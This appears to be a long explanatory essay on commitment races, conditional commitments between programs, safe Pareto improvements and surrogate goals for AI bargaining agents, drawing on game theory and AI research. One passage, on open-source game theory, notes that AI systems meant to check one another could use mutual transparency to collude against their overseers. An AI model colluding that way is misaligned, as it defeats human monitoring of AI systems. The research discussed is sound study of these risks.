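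Who is ahead in this race depends on what each agent knew about the other when it committed, not on clock time. Row can commit a year after Column and still win if she knew nothing of his plans and he had predicted hers. Even thinking can put an agent behind. If Row works out that Column will probably go straight, she will want to swerve, so she may prefer to commit before working it out. Kokotajlo accepts that agents also have a reason to learn more before doing anything drastic, but he thinks the pressure to be early will make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best.

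In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, meaning anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. They have 20 units of energy to divide. System A gets one point from each unit but can't use more than ten, and system B gets half a point from each unit.

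| | Energy for A | Energy for B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 6⅔ | 13⅓ | 6⅔ | 6⅔ |

Both divisions are defensible. But if A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the other, their claims total 23⅓ units, and each regards the other as a bully. They go to war although neither meant to take advantage of the other.

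Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem, because people seldom fight destructive wars over such disagreements. But he says that an AI system could make a drastic commitment simply by changing its code, that others would find its commitment easier to believe than a person's, and that reputation might restrain it less.

### Accepting an unfair demand only sometimes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and advanced AI, thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He would choose at random whether to accept an unfair demand, with a lower chance of accepting larger demands. Suppose he and another person have $10 to divide, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other person demands $6 and will otherwise leave them both with nothing, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand brings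 in slightly less than $5 on average. For any demand d above $5, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/d. Nobody can then gain by demanding more than $5, however early they commit to it.

A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) suggests the same approach to Chicken. When Column sees that Row has thrown out her wheel, he goes straight just often enough to make her regret it. If he goes straight with probability r, her expected payoff is 5 − 10r. When r is above 1/5, this is less than the 3 she would get if both swerved.

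With this policy, people who disagree about what is fair lose some deals, but not all of them. If one person thinks she deserves $6 and the other thinks she deserves $5, they lose about one deal in six.

The policy is itself a commitment, though, because once Row's wheel is gone, going straight a fifth of the time gives Column −0.2 on average, while swerving would give him 1. Row must also know about his policy before she acts, and take it into account. Suppose a share f of Column's opponents check his policy first and swerve if he won't always yield, while the rest have already committed to going straight. If he always yields, he gets 1 against both kinds. If he goes straight a fifth of the time, he expects 3f − 0.2(1 − f), which is better only when f is above 3/8.

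An opponent may have good reason not to find out what a player's policy is. Column adopted his policy so that Row's demands wouldn't determine what he does, and Row may ignore his policy for the same reason. If she thinks most people give in, she may commit to going straight without checking whether he would. The policy works well when most players either have a similar one or respond to players who do, but a player in a race to commit first may not be able to count on this.

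### Committing before looking

A forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent only needs to commit before it looks at what the others have committed to, and it can put off looking. Both sides can therefore think for as long as they like and settle on a sensible demand before looking.

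Their demands may still overlap a little, so the post proposes graduated punishments. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each side destroys whatever the other has above 49 percent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment triggers a smaller one in return. If each side ends up with x percent, then x = 49 − (51 − x)/2, so x = 47, which is three points less than an even split.

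The further half point is meant to discourage greed. Without it, a player could demand 70 percent at no risk, since it would get 70 percent from a timid opponent and 49 percent from anyone else.

Larger overlaps destroy much more of the pie. If both sides demanded 60 percent under the same rule, each would keep only 20 percent, and if both demanded two thirds, they would destroy all of it. The proposal therefore depends on each side guessing roughly what the other will consider fair. According to the post, superintelligent agents would probably be good at this.

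Its author soon worried that an agent choosing a sensible demand might unintentionally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced. Four days after publication, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an agent refuses all ultimatums but considers making one exception, for an opponent that locked itself into an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. The exception seems worth making because it would avoid fights with such opponents and, since they didn't know about it, wouldn't encourage more of them. But if careful agents all make it, the opponents who rushed into ultimatums do best, which gives agents a reason to race again. The author still thinks graduated punishment could stop a small overlap from escalating, but no longer thinks it is easy to avoid the other side's influence.

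A reader replied that refusing such an ultimatum punishes whoever decided to lock it in. As with the rock, this deters only people who can foresee the refusal.

### Bargaining power and responsiveness

Martín Soto argues that the main difficulty remains even for an updateless agent, which might seem to have no need to race because it does whatever it would have committed to in advance. An agent can always choose the best response if it lets its action depend on what the other does, but others can exploit this. It can prevent that by acting the same way whatever the other does, but then it may end up in a conflict that it could have avoided.

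In Chicken, suppose Row has to choose between always going straight and responding to what Column does. She thinks there is a probability d that Column will look at her policy and adapt to it, and that otherwise he has already committed to going straight. If she always goes straight, her expected payoff is 5d − 5(1 − d) = 10d − 5. If she is responsive, she gets 1 either way, because a Column who looks will see that he can safely go straight. She should therefore always go straight if d is above 0.6. If both drivers think that d is 0.7, both will go straight and crash, even though each chose well given a belief that looked reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

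Yudkowsky objects that a properly updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it reacts to anything it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees and says he exaggerated when he described such agents as scared to learn. But the agent's earlier self still has to decide which information should affect its actions. Soto argues that no rule makes this decision correctly for every belief the agent might have about others, and agents that start with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

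Another reader suggests, as a compromise, that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but free to use whatever it can calculate. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that every other agent would accept this restriction, since an agent that ignored it might gain by exploiting those that followed it.

Soto also doubts that greater intelligence alone will solve the problem. A player who gets better at the board game Go will find it easier to beat humans, but not to beat a copy of itself. More capable bargainers can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more than the other side.

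An agent might at least postpone the riskiest part of its thinking, working out what particular opponents will do, until it has settled on a policy. It could study bargaining in general first. It would still commit without predicting its opponents' choices, but it would know more than if it had committed immediately.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) is about agents that become updateless too early. Agents that others know to be updateless have an advantage in a race, so AI systems might hastily adopt a version of updatelessness that can't cope with ideas they haven't yet thought of. An open-minded agent would do what its earlier self would have chosen if that self had understood what the agent understands now. System A could then consider the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution even if it hadn't heard of that solution when it adopted its policy. But two such agents would still not let their demands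 depend on each other's, so open-mindedness helps less with commitments made without knowing about an opponent than with those made without knowing about an idea.

### Programs that read each other

A conditional commitment makes a player's action depend on what the other player has committed to, so the player doesn't have to choose between giving way to everyone and giving way to no one. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed modelling this with computer programs. The players submit their programs at the same time, and each program reads the other's code before choosing an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

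In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. If only one does, the other faces a defector and gets at most 1. A one-sided promise to cooperate fails because Column can defect without changing what Row does, which this program prevents.

But if one player adds a space or renames a variable, the programs no longer match and both defect. The players therefore have to agree in advance on the exact text.

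A program that looks for proofs avoids this problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies one called DupocBot, which stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to some length for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will too, and its axioms prove only true statements.

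Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, both programs cooperate". Logicians know how to write sentences that refer to themselves in this way.

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then there is also a proof that L has a proof, because one can check the original step by step.
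2. Together, these two proofs give a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Each program cooperates if it finds such a proof, so both cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what L states, so these steps prove L.
5. L therefore has a proof, and it follows from step 3 that both programs cooperate.

The programs need to search proofs long enough to contain this argument. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the copies cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. Unlike the program that compares code, DupocBot can also cooperate with differently written programs.

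A program can also run the other program instead of looking for a proof about it. If both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a solution in which the program cooperates with some small probability ε without running the opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does. The chain of simulations then eventually ends, and two such programs always cooperate. Against this program, an opponent that always defects gets 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε on average, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if ε is below 2/3.

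Until recently, researchers studied only programs written by people. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models can write programs for such games, including some that read an opponent's code and adapt to it.

### How much the programs need to see

Real players seldom see each other's code in full, so Duclaux and colleagues give each program only a belief about which program it is facing. They prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, even when part of each program is visible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect.

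They also simulated populations of eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and DupocBot. Programs that earned more than average became more common. With full transparency, every simulated population ended up cooperating completely, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. DupocBot was part of every fully cooperative equilibrium.

With partial transparency, a program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it was facing a program it would cooperate with. Full cooperation appeared suddenly when transparency reached a threshold. When programs required 80 percent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signals removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48 percent, full cooperation became possible, and every population reached it. When programs required 50 percent confidence, the threshold was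 14 percent if the signals compared the programs' behavior and 7 percent if they compared their code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs, and these results assume one answer. With the other answer, about 96 percent of populations reach full cooperation when transparency is complete, and there is no longer a single threshold when it is partial. Duclaux and colleagues do not consider cooperation desirable in every case. If AI systems are supposed to check one another, cooperating would mean colluding against their overseers, so a designer might want to keep transparency low.

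### Too many equilibria

It is fairly clear what the players should use their programs to achieve in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in Chicken. A folk theorem for program games implies that programs can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least their security level. In Chicken that level is 1, so there are equilibria in which the drivers get 3 each, 5 and 1, 1 and 5, or anything in between. If Row submits her program from an equilibrium that gives her 5, and Column submits his from one that gives him 5, the programs don't match and the drivers may crash.

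DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show that players can miscoordinate even if they can make their commitments conditional. Their example is about scheduling a meeting, but it also works in Chicken. Suppose one program always goes straight, and a more careful one swerves against that program but otherwise goes straight. If Column has submitted the careful program with probability p, Row's expected payoff is 10p − 5 from always going straight and 1 − 6p from the careful program, so always going straight is better if p is above 3/8. If both drivers expect the other to be careful, both submit the program that always goes straight, and they crash.

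Reading each other's code doesn't help the drivers here, because they must choose their programs before reading anything. They now compete to submit the less accommodating program.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who can't agree on who should win may still be able to make losing less harmful. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how a game is played that can't leave any player worse off than before. The players don't have to agree about what would have happened without the change. In Chicken, both may privately expect to win, or say so as a bargaining tactic, and then neither would accept a coin toss.

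*Promises Made, Promises Kept* shows how players can sometimes achieve such an improvement by giving up actions. It makes two assumptions about how people play:

- Removing a strictly dominated action doesn't change what the players do.
- If two games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs, the players make corresponding choices in both.

In the earlier game, both players gained when Row gave up top, her dominant action. This simple example needs only the first assumption.

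The second assumption allows improvements in games whose outcome nobody knows. Suppose that before playing Chicken, each driver chooses between a heavy car and a light one. If both choose heavy cars, the payoffs are the usual ones. If only one does, that driver gets 6 and the other gets −6. If both choose light cars, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
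| Row swerves | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Row goes straight | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |

Swerving in a heavy car is always better than doing anything in a light one, so both choose heavy cars and play ordinary Chicken. If they both give up heavy cars, each payoff is 2.5 plus half of what it would have been, so every comparison between swerving and going straight comes out the same way. If they would have crashed in heavy cars, they still crash, but each gets 0 instead of −5. If Row would have won, she still wins, and Column gets 3 instead of 1. Neither could give up heavy cars alone, so each has to do it on condition that the other does.

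The drivers' gain from light cars depends on the other payoffs changing along with the crash payoff. If the drivers changed only the crash payoff in ordinary Chicken, raising it to 0, they would have less reason to swerve. In the mixed equilibrium, each would go straight two thirds of the time, they would crash 44 percent of the time, and each driver's expected payoff would fall from 2.5 to 1.67. With light cars, each goes straight a quarter of the time, as in ordinary Chicken, and has an expected payoff of 3.75.

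In larger games, checking that a proposed removal is safe can be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* proves that this is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem that no known method solves quickly in every case.

### Playing for tokens

Players who have no suitable actions to give up can sometimes create a better game. In a token game, each player writes a move on a note, and they reveal their notes at the same time. The notes affect the outcome only because the players have committed in advance to what they will do for each pair of notes.

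*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The payoffs are the usual ones, except that a crash gives both players −9. Column also has an extra action, conceding, which gives Row 8 and Column 0. Column would not normally concede, because swerving is always better for him. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, so both can gain if he concedes and Row pays him.

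| Row's note | Column's note | What they do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Swerve | Column concedes and Row pays him 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | Straight | Column concedes and Row pays him 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | Column concedes and Row pays him 4 | 4, 4 |
| Straight | Straight | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |

Each payoff is again 2.5 plus half the original payoff. The players should therefore write down whatever they would otherwise have done, and no outcome is worse for either player than it was before.

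In ordinary Chicken, token games can't help. When Row wins, Row gets 5 and Column gets 1, and neither driver can get more without the other getting less. A safe improvement must therefore leave Row's 5 unchanged and, for the same reason, the 1 she gets when Column wins. To preserve the structure of the game, the improvement must multiply all her payoffs by one number and add another. The only way to do this without changing 5 or 1 is to change nothing, so a crash still gives her −5. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* proves that the same is true of any two-player game in which at least two different combinations of payoffs that might arise by default are already efficient.

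An outsider can remove this obstacle. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can sell a security whose value depends on the token outcome, safe improvements exist in nearly every game where the total payoff varies. In ordinary Chicken, each driver could sell an outsider, for 0.5, a security that pays 8 if both notes say "straight", and the drivers could agree to both swerve in that case. Each then gets 3 + 0.5 − 8 = −4.5, which is 0.5 more than they would get from crashing. After any other pair of notes, each also gets 0.5 more than usual, so the drivers have no reason to write anything different. If both write "straight" one time in sixteen, the outsider breaks even and each driver averages 3. This requires payoffs that the players can trade like money. The outsider also has to trust that the drivers haven't secretly agreed on their notes, since they could then keep the 0.5 and never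 pay the 8.

### Renegotiating a bad outcome

When there are several safe improvements, the players may disagree about which to use, restarting the argument the improvements are meant to avoid. A player may also refuse them all for fear that the other will make bolder demands once the worst outcome is less frightening.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for players who submit programs. Each program has a default way of playing. When two such programs meet, they compute the outcome of their defaults. If that outcome is wasteful, each program announces a set of better outcomes it would accept instead. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap, and otherwise the programs follow their defaults. A program's set can depend on the opponent's program, so a player can offer a modest compromise to a stubborn opponent without settling for it when a better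 deal is available.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will be willing to renegotiate at least to the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In Chicken, this is 1 for each driver. Row risks nothing by accepting 1 each instead of a crash, because Column gets no more than he would have got by giving way. The proof assumes players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The researchers also show that, in general, no higher payoff can be guaranteed.

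Despite this guarantee, both drivers can end up worse off. Suppose both expect to turn a crash into a payoff of 1 each. If the other driver swerves, a driver gets 5 by going straight and 3 by swerving. If the other goes straight, a driver gets 1 either way. Both may then go straight every time and get 1 each, less than the 2.5 they would each get in the ordinary mixed equilibrium. The theorem allows this because it compares a player's programs while holding fixed what that player believes about the other player's program.

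### Giving threats a harmless target

One player can sometimes make a safe improvement without the other's agreement. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could give his agent a surrogate goal by telling it to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

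Unlike a policy of refusing all threats, this doesn't make Alice worse off, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't need to judge how strong her bargaining position is.

The agent has to treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one, which is hard because a language model that knows nobody will be hurt may be less willing to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues tested four methods on 101 scenarios. Instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than training it on examples or dividing the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, translates any such threat into an ordinary one, and then responds to the translated message. Each step has its own prompt, and the last prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals. This method also had the fewest side effects, since it leaves messages without surrogate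 threats unchanged.

Alice must believe that the agent cares about burned money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both are equally likely to work. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of real harm. But if Alice hasn't noticed the surrogate goal and threatens real harm anyway, his agent will refuse more often than Bob would have wanted, and he will suffer the consequences.

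## What a lost capability costs

Like Bob's surrogate goal, every self-limitation carries some risk that the other player won't respond to it. Self-limitation can also hurt the player who adopts it in situations other than the game it was meant for. A driver without a steering wheel may win at Chicken, but she can't steer around a fallen tree on the way home.

### When the gain covers the cost

Suppose that a share s of Row's opponents won't yield whatever they see, and that being unable to swerve costs her c in the rest of her life. If she throws away her wheel, she gets 5 from opponents who yield and −5 from those who don't, so she expects 5 − 10s − c. If she keeps it, she swerves for the opponents who won't yield, which gives her 1, and gets the 2.5 of the mixed equilibrium from the others. She then expects 2.5 − 1.5s. Throwing away the wheel therefore pays only if

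c < 2.5 − 8.5s

| Share who won't yield | Row's payoff without a wheel, before subtracting c | Row's payoff with a wheel | Limiting herself pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 2.35 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.05 | Never pays |

Once s passes 5/17, or about 29 percent, Row should keep her wheel even if losing it would cost her nothing elsewhere.

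The comparison assumes that all the other opponents see the missing wheel in time and swerve. It also assumes that a Row who keeps her wheel can tell during the game which opponents won't yield, and that she plays the mixed equilibrium with the rest. If custom would have led both her and them to swerve, Row would have got 3 in those games without limiting herself, and the condition becomes c < 2 − 8s.

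The size of the crash matters more. If each driver lost 50 in a crash instead of 5, throwing away the wheel would never be worthwhile once about 4 percent of opponents refused to yield. But Row may incur c only once and use the limit many times. With ten opponents and s = 0.1, she could accept a c of up to 16.5.

### Committing before demand is known

A player often has to commit before knowing which abilities she will need. In the earlier quantity game, the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 minus the total quantity sold. Firms that choose at the same time earn 16 each, while a leader earns 18 by selling 6 units. Now suppose the 12 is replaced by either 12 + d or 12 − d, with equal probability, and the firms learn which only after the leader has had its chance to commit.

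A leader that commits to 6 still earns 18 on average. If it waits, both firms adjust to demand and earn 16 + d²/9 on average. Waiting earns 17 when d is 3, so the leader should commit, but 20 when d is 6, so it should wait. The two choices earn the same when d is about 4.2, a swing in demand of about 35 percent either way.

According to Ruble's *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* (2016), Spencer and Brander's *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (1992) found that with linear demand, a leader gives up commitment altogether once demand is volatile enough. This can happen even if the firm doesn't dislike risk. Dewit and Leahy's *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly* (2006) explains that a flexible firm's average profit rises with uncertainty because it sells more when demand is good and less when it is bad. In the example with d = 6, a firm that waits earns 36 when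 demand is good and 4 when it is bad.

Spencer and Brander's leader must make its whole investment either early or late. The economist Giovanni Maggi let it split the investment. Suppose the leader makes 3 units in advance, always sells them, and can make more once it knows demand. In bad times it sells only those 3 units and earns 4.5, compared with 4 if it had waited. In good times it expands to 6 units and earns 36, the same as if it had waited. It averages 20.25, more than it would by either waiting or committing to 6 units.

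Maggi proved that some early commitment pays if profitable sales are possible even in the worst outcome. But the gain can be small. In this example it is 0.25, compared with 2 when demand is certain, because the advance stock influences the rival only when demand is low. Ruble adds that a firm that can build in stages may become the leader simply because its rival has to build everything at once.

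A firm can also start paying for a commitment before the commitment binds it. Dewit and Leahy cite a case from the chemical industry, where a titanium dioxide plant took at least four years to build. Du Pont had begun to expand, but Kerr-McGee announced its own plans before Du Pont had finished, and Du Pont had to revise its plans.

Greater uncertainty can make rigidity more valuable relative to flexibility, as it does in *Inflexible Repositioning*, a model of firms that choose their positions in a market. When future demand is uncertain enough, one firm commits never to move and the other stays flexible. The first firm's rigidity softens the competition between them, so both gain.

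### Players with forced moves

A player with no choices left is easy to exploit. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) studies this with programs that learn simple games by playing against themselves. One of the games is Kuhn poker, in which two players each put 1 into the pot and receive one of three cards. Each can pass or bet 1 more, and a player facing a bet must match it or fold. If both play perfectly, the first player loses about 0.056 per hand on average.

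Halfway through each run, Kujur permanently removed some of the first player's options. The table gives the first player's average result per hand after the change.

| First player's remaining options | Opponent keeps learning | Opponent keeps its equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|
| None: must pass, then fold if the opponent bets | −0.926 | −0.221 |
| Must pass at first, but can match a bet or fold | −0.065 | −0.053 |
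| All | −0.034 | −0.053 |

A first player with no options loses 1 whenever the opponent bets, and the opponent quickly learned to bet almost every time. Most of the loss came from the opponent adapting, since an opponent that didn't adapt won much less. When Kujur restored the options, the first player's results recovered almost immediately.

Kujur concludes that one remaining choice is enough to prevent the collapse, provided that it comes up in play. This is less general than it looks in Kuhn poker, where the first player has an equilibrium strategy that never opens with a bet. In theory, the player therefore loses nothing by giving up that option, while the choice between matching a bet and folding is valuable. Kujur's own formula for the benefit of a remaining choice multiplies how often it comes up by how much it is worth, so a choice of little value would give little protection.

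The damage was smaller in games that aren't zero-sum. In a game where two players earned points when both matched a target, forcing one to use a single action lowered their average score only from 1.57 to 1.44. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's performance did not collapse when it could no longer cooperate, because defecting was already its equilibrium action.

Being predictable helps Row in Chicken because Column also wants to avoid a crash, but a poker opponent would use it against her. If her self-limitation also dictated her moves in poker, and a point were worth the same in both games, she would lose more in three hands than the 2.5 points she could gain at Chicken.

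### The next opponent

Even within one game, a rigid rule may work against one opponent and fail against another. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described "extortionate" strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Such a strategy fixes the player's chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round so that, in the long run, the player's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the opponent's. The opponent can earn more only by increasing the extortioner's earnings even more.

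One of these strategies, Extort-2, sets the multiple at 2. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Against a player who always cooperates, Extort-2 cooperates three quarters of the time. It averages 3.5 points per round, and the cooperator averages 2.25. Against a copy of itself, it ends up defecting forever, and each copy gets 1 point per round.

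Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament with 204 strategies. Extort-2 outscored its opponent in 85 percent of its matches but finished 200th, averaging 1.82 points per round. The winner averaged 2.94 but outscored its opponent in only 23 percent of its matches. The most successful strategies cooperated with one another and extorted only weaker opponents, which a player with a rigid rule can't do.

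People also resist extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students in Germany each play 60 rounds against a program. Some programs were extortionate, and others were "generous", meaning they were not designed to earn more than the student. Both kinds rewarded cooperation about equally, so students who cared only about money should have cooperated fully with either. The extortionate programs should then have earned more than the generous ones.

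Students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68 percent with the generous ones, and the generous programs earned over 18 percent more. Refusing to cooperate also cost the students money. Against the most extortionate program, each drop of 10 percentage points in a student's cooperation rate cost the student about 1.1 cents per round and the program about 2.9 cents.

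The researchers didn't tell the students that they were playing against a program, so some students may have hoped to change its behavior. An extortioner who was visibly unable to change might have done better. But more than half of the students said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions, and they might have refused to give in anyway. In the inequality above, an unfair demand may itself raise s.

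A player who doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces may have no single commitment that works against every kind. *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry* (2022) gives an example in which a dominant firm doesn't know which of two products a start-up will make. No commitment, even a randomized one, keeps both kinds of start-up out of the market.

### Becoming easier to read

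Conditional commitments between programs work only if each can understand the other, so an agent may have to become less capable to be understood. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how large this loss might be. The researchers trained language models to solve school mathematics problems. Models trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that people found hard to check. Models also trained to convince a smaller model that checked their work wrote clearer solutions, but their accuracy was about 60 percent instead of 80. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax".

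Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found a larger loss of accuracy with a smaller model. Their model got 57.0 percent of answers right when they trained it only for accuracy, and 22.3 percent when they also trained it to write checkable solutions. They then kept the accurate model unchanged and trained a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. Together, the two models got 56.9 percent right.

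The rewritten solutions were shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check. They suggest that part of the original loss may have come from making the model write its proof without reasoning first.

Thinking is harder to separate from explaining in a game than in mathematics. Someone checking a mathematical solution only needs to know whether it is correct, not how the first model found it. An opponent needs to know what the agent will do, and a clear explanation written by a second program doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The agent would have to let the readable program choose its action. It could limit this to its dealings with other agents and keep its more complicated reasoning for everything else. Its opponents could then search the simple program for mistakes to exploit.

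### Choosing the wrong limit

A player can also misjudge how strict the limit should be. In the game where Row gains by giving up top, she does best by committing to play it just under two thirds of the time, but only if Column knows the exact probability.

Suppose instead that he watches ten of her earlier moves and plays left if she chose top in six or fewer. If she plays top about two thirds of the time, there is a 56 percent chance that he will see it seven or more times and play right. Her average payoff is about 2.55, less than the 3 she gets by giving up top completely. She does best to play top about 36 percent of the time, which gives her 3.3. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) similarly finds that the best commitment to make when a follower is perfectly informed can be far from ideal when followers have seen only a few moves.

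### Narrow, partial and temporary limits

The simplest way to reduce c is to give up only what the game requires. Row could fit a lock that holds her wheel straight on this stretch of road and nowhere else. If Column can inspect the lock, it is as convincing as a missing wheel. But it doesn't reduce the risk of meeting someone who won't yield.

She could reduce that risk by programming the lock to open when the other driver really can't swerve. She would then get 1 from those opponents instead of −5. But ordinary drivers may pretend that they can't swerve, which would lower her payoff from 5 to 1. If a tenth of her opponents can't swerve, the exception is worthwhile only if fewer than a sixth of the others can fake it.

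A penalty can allow for emergencies without an explicit exception. Suppose Row loses 10 if she swerves. In an ordinary game she would rather crash and get −5 than swerve and get 1 − 10 = −9, so the penalty works as well as a missing steering wheel. If there are children in the car and a crash would give her a payoff of −1,000, she will swerve and accept the penalty. The penalty has to be above 6, though, or Column will know that she would still swerve in an ordinary game.

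A partial limit, like the leader's advance stock of 3 units, sets a bound and leaves the player free within it. In *The Limits of Commitment* (2022), an earlier version of their study, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier find that adding options to the leader's list of possible commitments always helps her, while dividing the existing ones more finely can hurt her. A finer division makes her commitments more precise but takes away some of her freedom to adjust.

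Bounds also suit people who want to control their own future choices. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) ask how someone should restrict their later spending if they expect both temptation and new information about their needs. They find that the best restriction always includes a minimum level of savings.

A limit can also be partial, with only a small penalty for breaking it, and this sometimes works better than a binding limit. If one of the two shops at opposite ends of a street commits irrevocably to a price of 1.5, it earns about 0.56 and its rival earns about 0.78.

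Now suppose the first shop announces a price of 1.5 but can pay 0.02 to change it after seeing the rival's price.

1. If the rival charges less than 1.6, the first shop gains more than 0.02 by cutting its price, so it does.
2. The rival can earn at most 0.56 if this happens.
3. If the rival charges 1.6, the first shop has no reason to cut its price, and the rival earns 0.72.
4. The rival therefore charges 1.6, and the first shop keeps its price at 1.5 and earns about 0.83.

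The rival keeps its price up because the first shop can still change its own, and the small cost of changing means that the first shop doesn't have to. *The 1.5th Mover Advantage* (Henkel, 2002) finds more generally that a player can profit from a partly binding commitment when each player's best response rises with the other's action.

A temporary limit harms the player less because he gets the lost ability back, but his opponent may wait for the limit to end. If Column can put off the game until Row's lock opens, he can expect a payoff of 2.5 instead of the 1 he would get by swerving now. He will therefore wait unless the delay would lower his payoff by more than 1.5.

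Even a very short commitment can shift a bargain in favour of the player who seems to be in the weaker position. In a standard model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie that shrinks with each round. If it shrinks by 10 percent each time, the first proposer gets about 53 percent. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both players visibly commit to a share for one round at a time. Committing slightly reduces a player's payoff, and the reduction rises with the share. When the reduction is close to zero and there are many possible rounds, the second player gets the 53 percent instead.

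A player can also keep her own abilities for other purposes by appointing an agent who acts under the limit in her place, as an owner does by appointing an aggressive manager. This works only if rivals believe that she won't overrule the agent, and she still bears the loss if the agent meets a rival who won't yield.

### Do better predictors make better commitments?

A player who predicts well can avoid many of these losses by choosing when to limit herself. Suppose that 40 percent of Row's opponents won't yield. If she throws away her wheel every time, she gets 1 on average, compared with 1.9 if she always keeps it. Now suppose she can judge before each game whether her opponent will yield, and is right 90 percent of the time about each kind. If she throws away her wheel only when she expects him to yield, she gets about 3 on average. This is better than always keeping the wheel if she is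 right more than about 62 percent of the time about each kind and the wheel costs nothing to replace.

Other abilities can also reduce what a player loses by committing. *Fighting over Uncertain Demand* (Dewit and Leahy, 1999) compares two firms that can invest before or after they learn what demand will be. The firm with lower production costs still invests early at levels of uncertainty where its rival would rather wait. If the difference in costs is large enough, only the lower-cost firm commits when uncertainty is moderate.

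Good prediction is less useful when opponents know about it. If they learn that Row keeps her wheel whenever she expects them not to yield, they have a reason to seem stubborn, just as the human in the number game had a reason to write 9. Row therefore has to decide how much to rely on her predictions before her opponents can exploit them.

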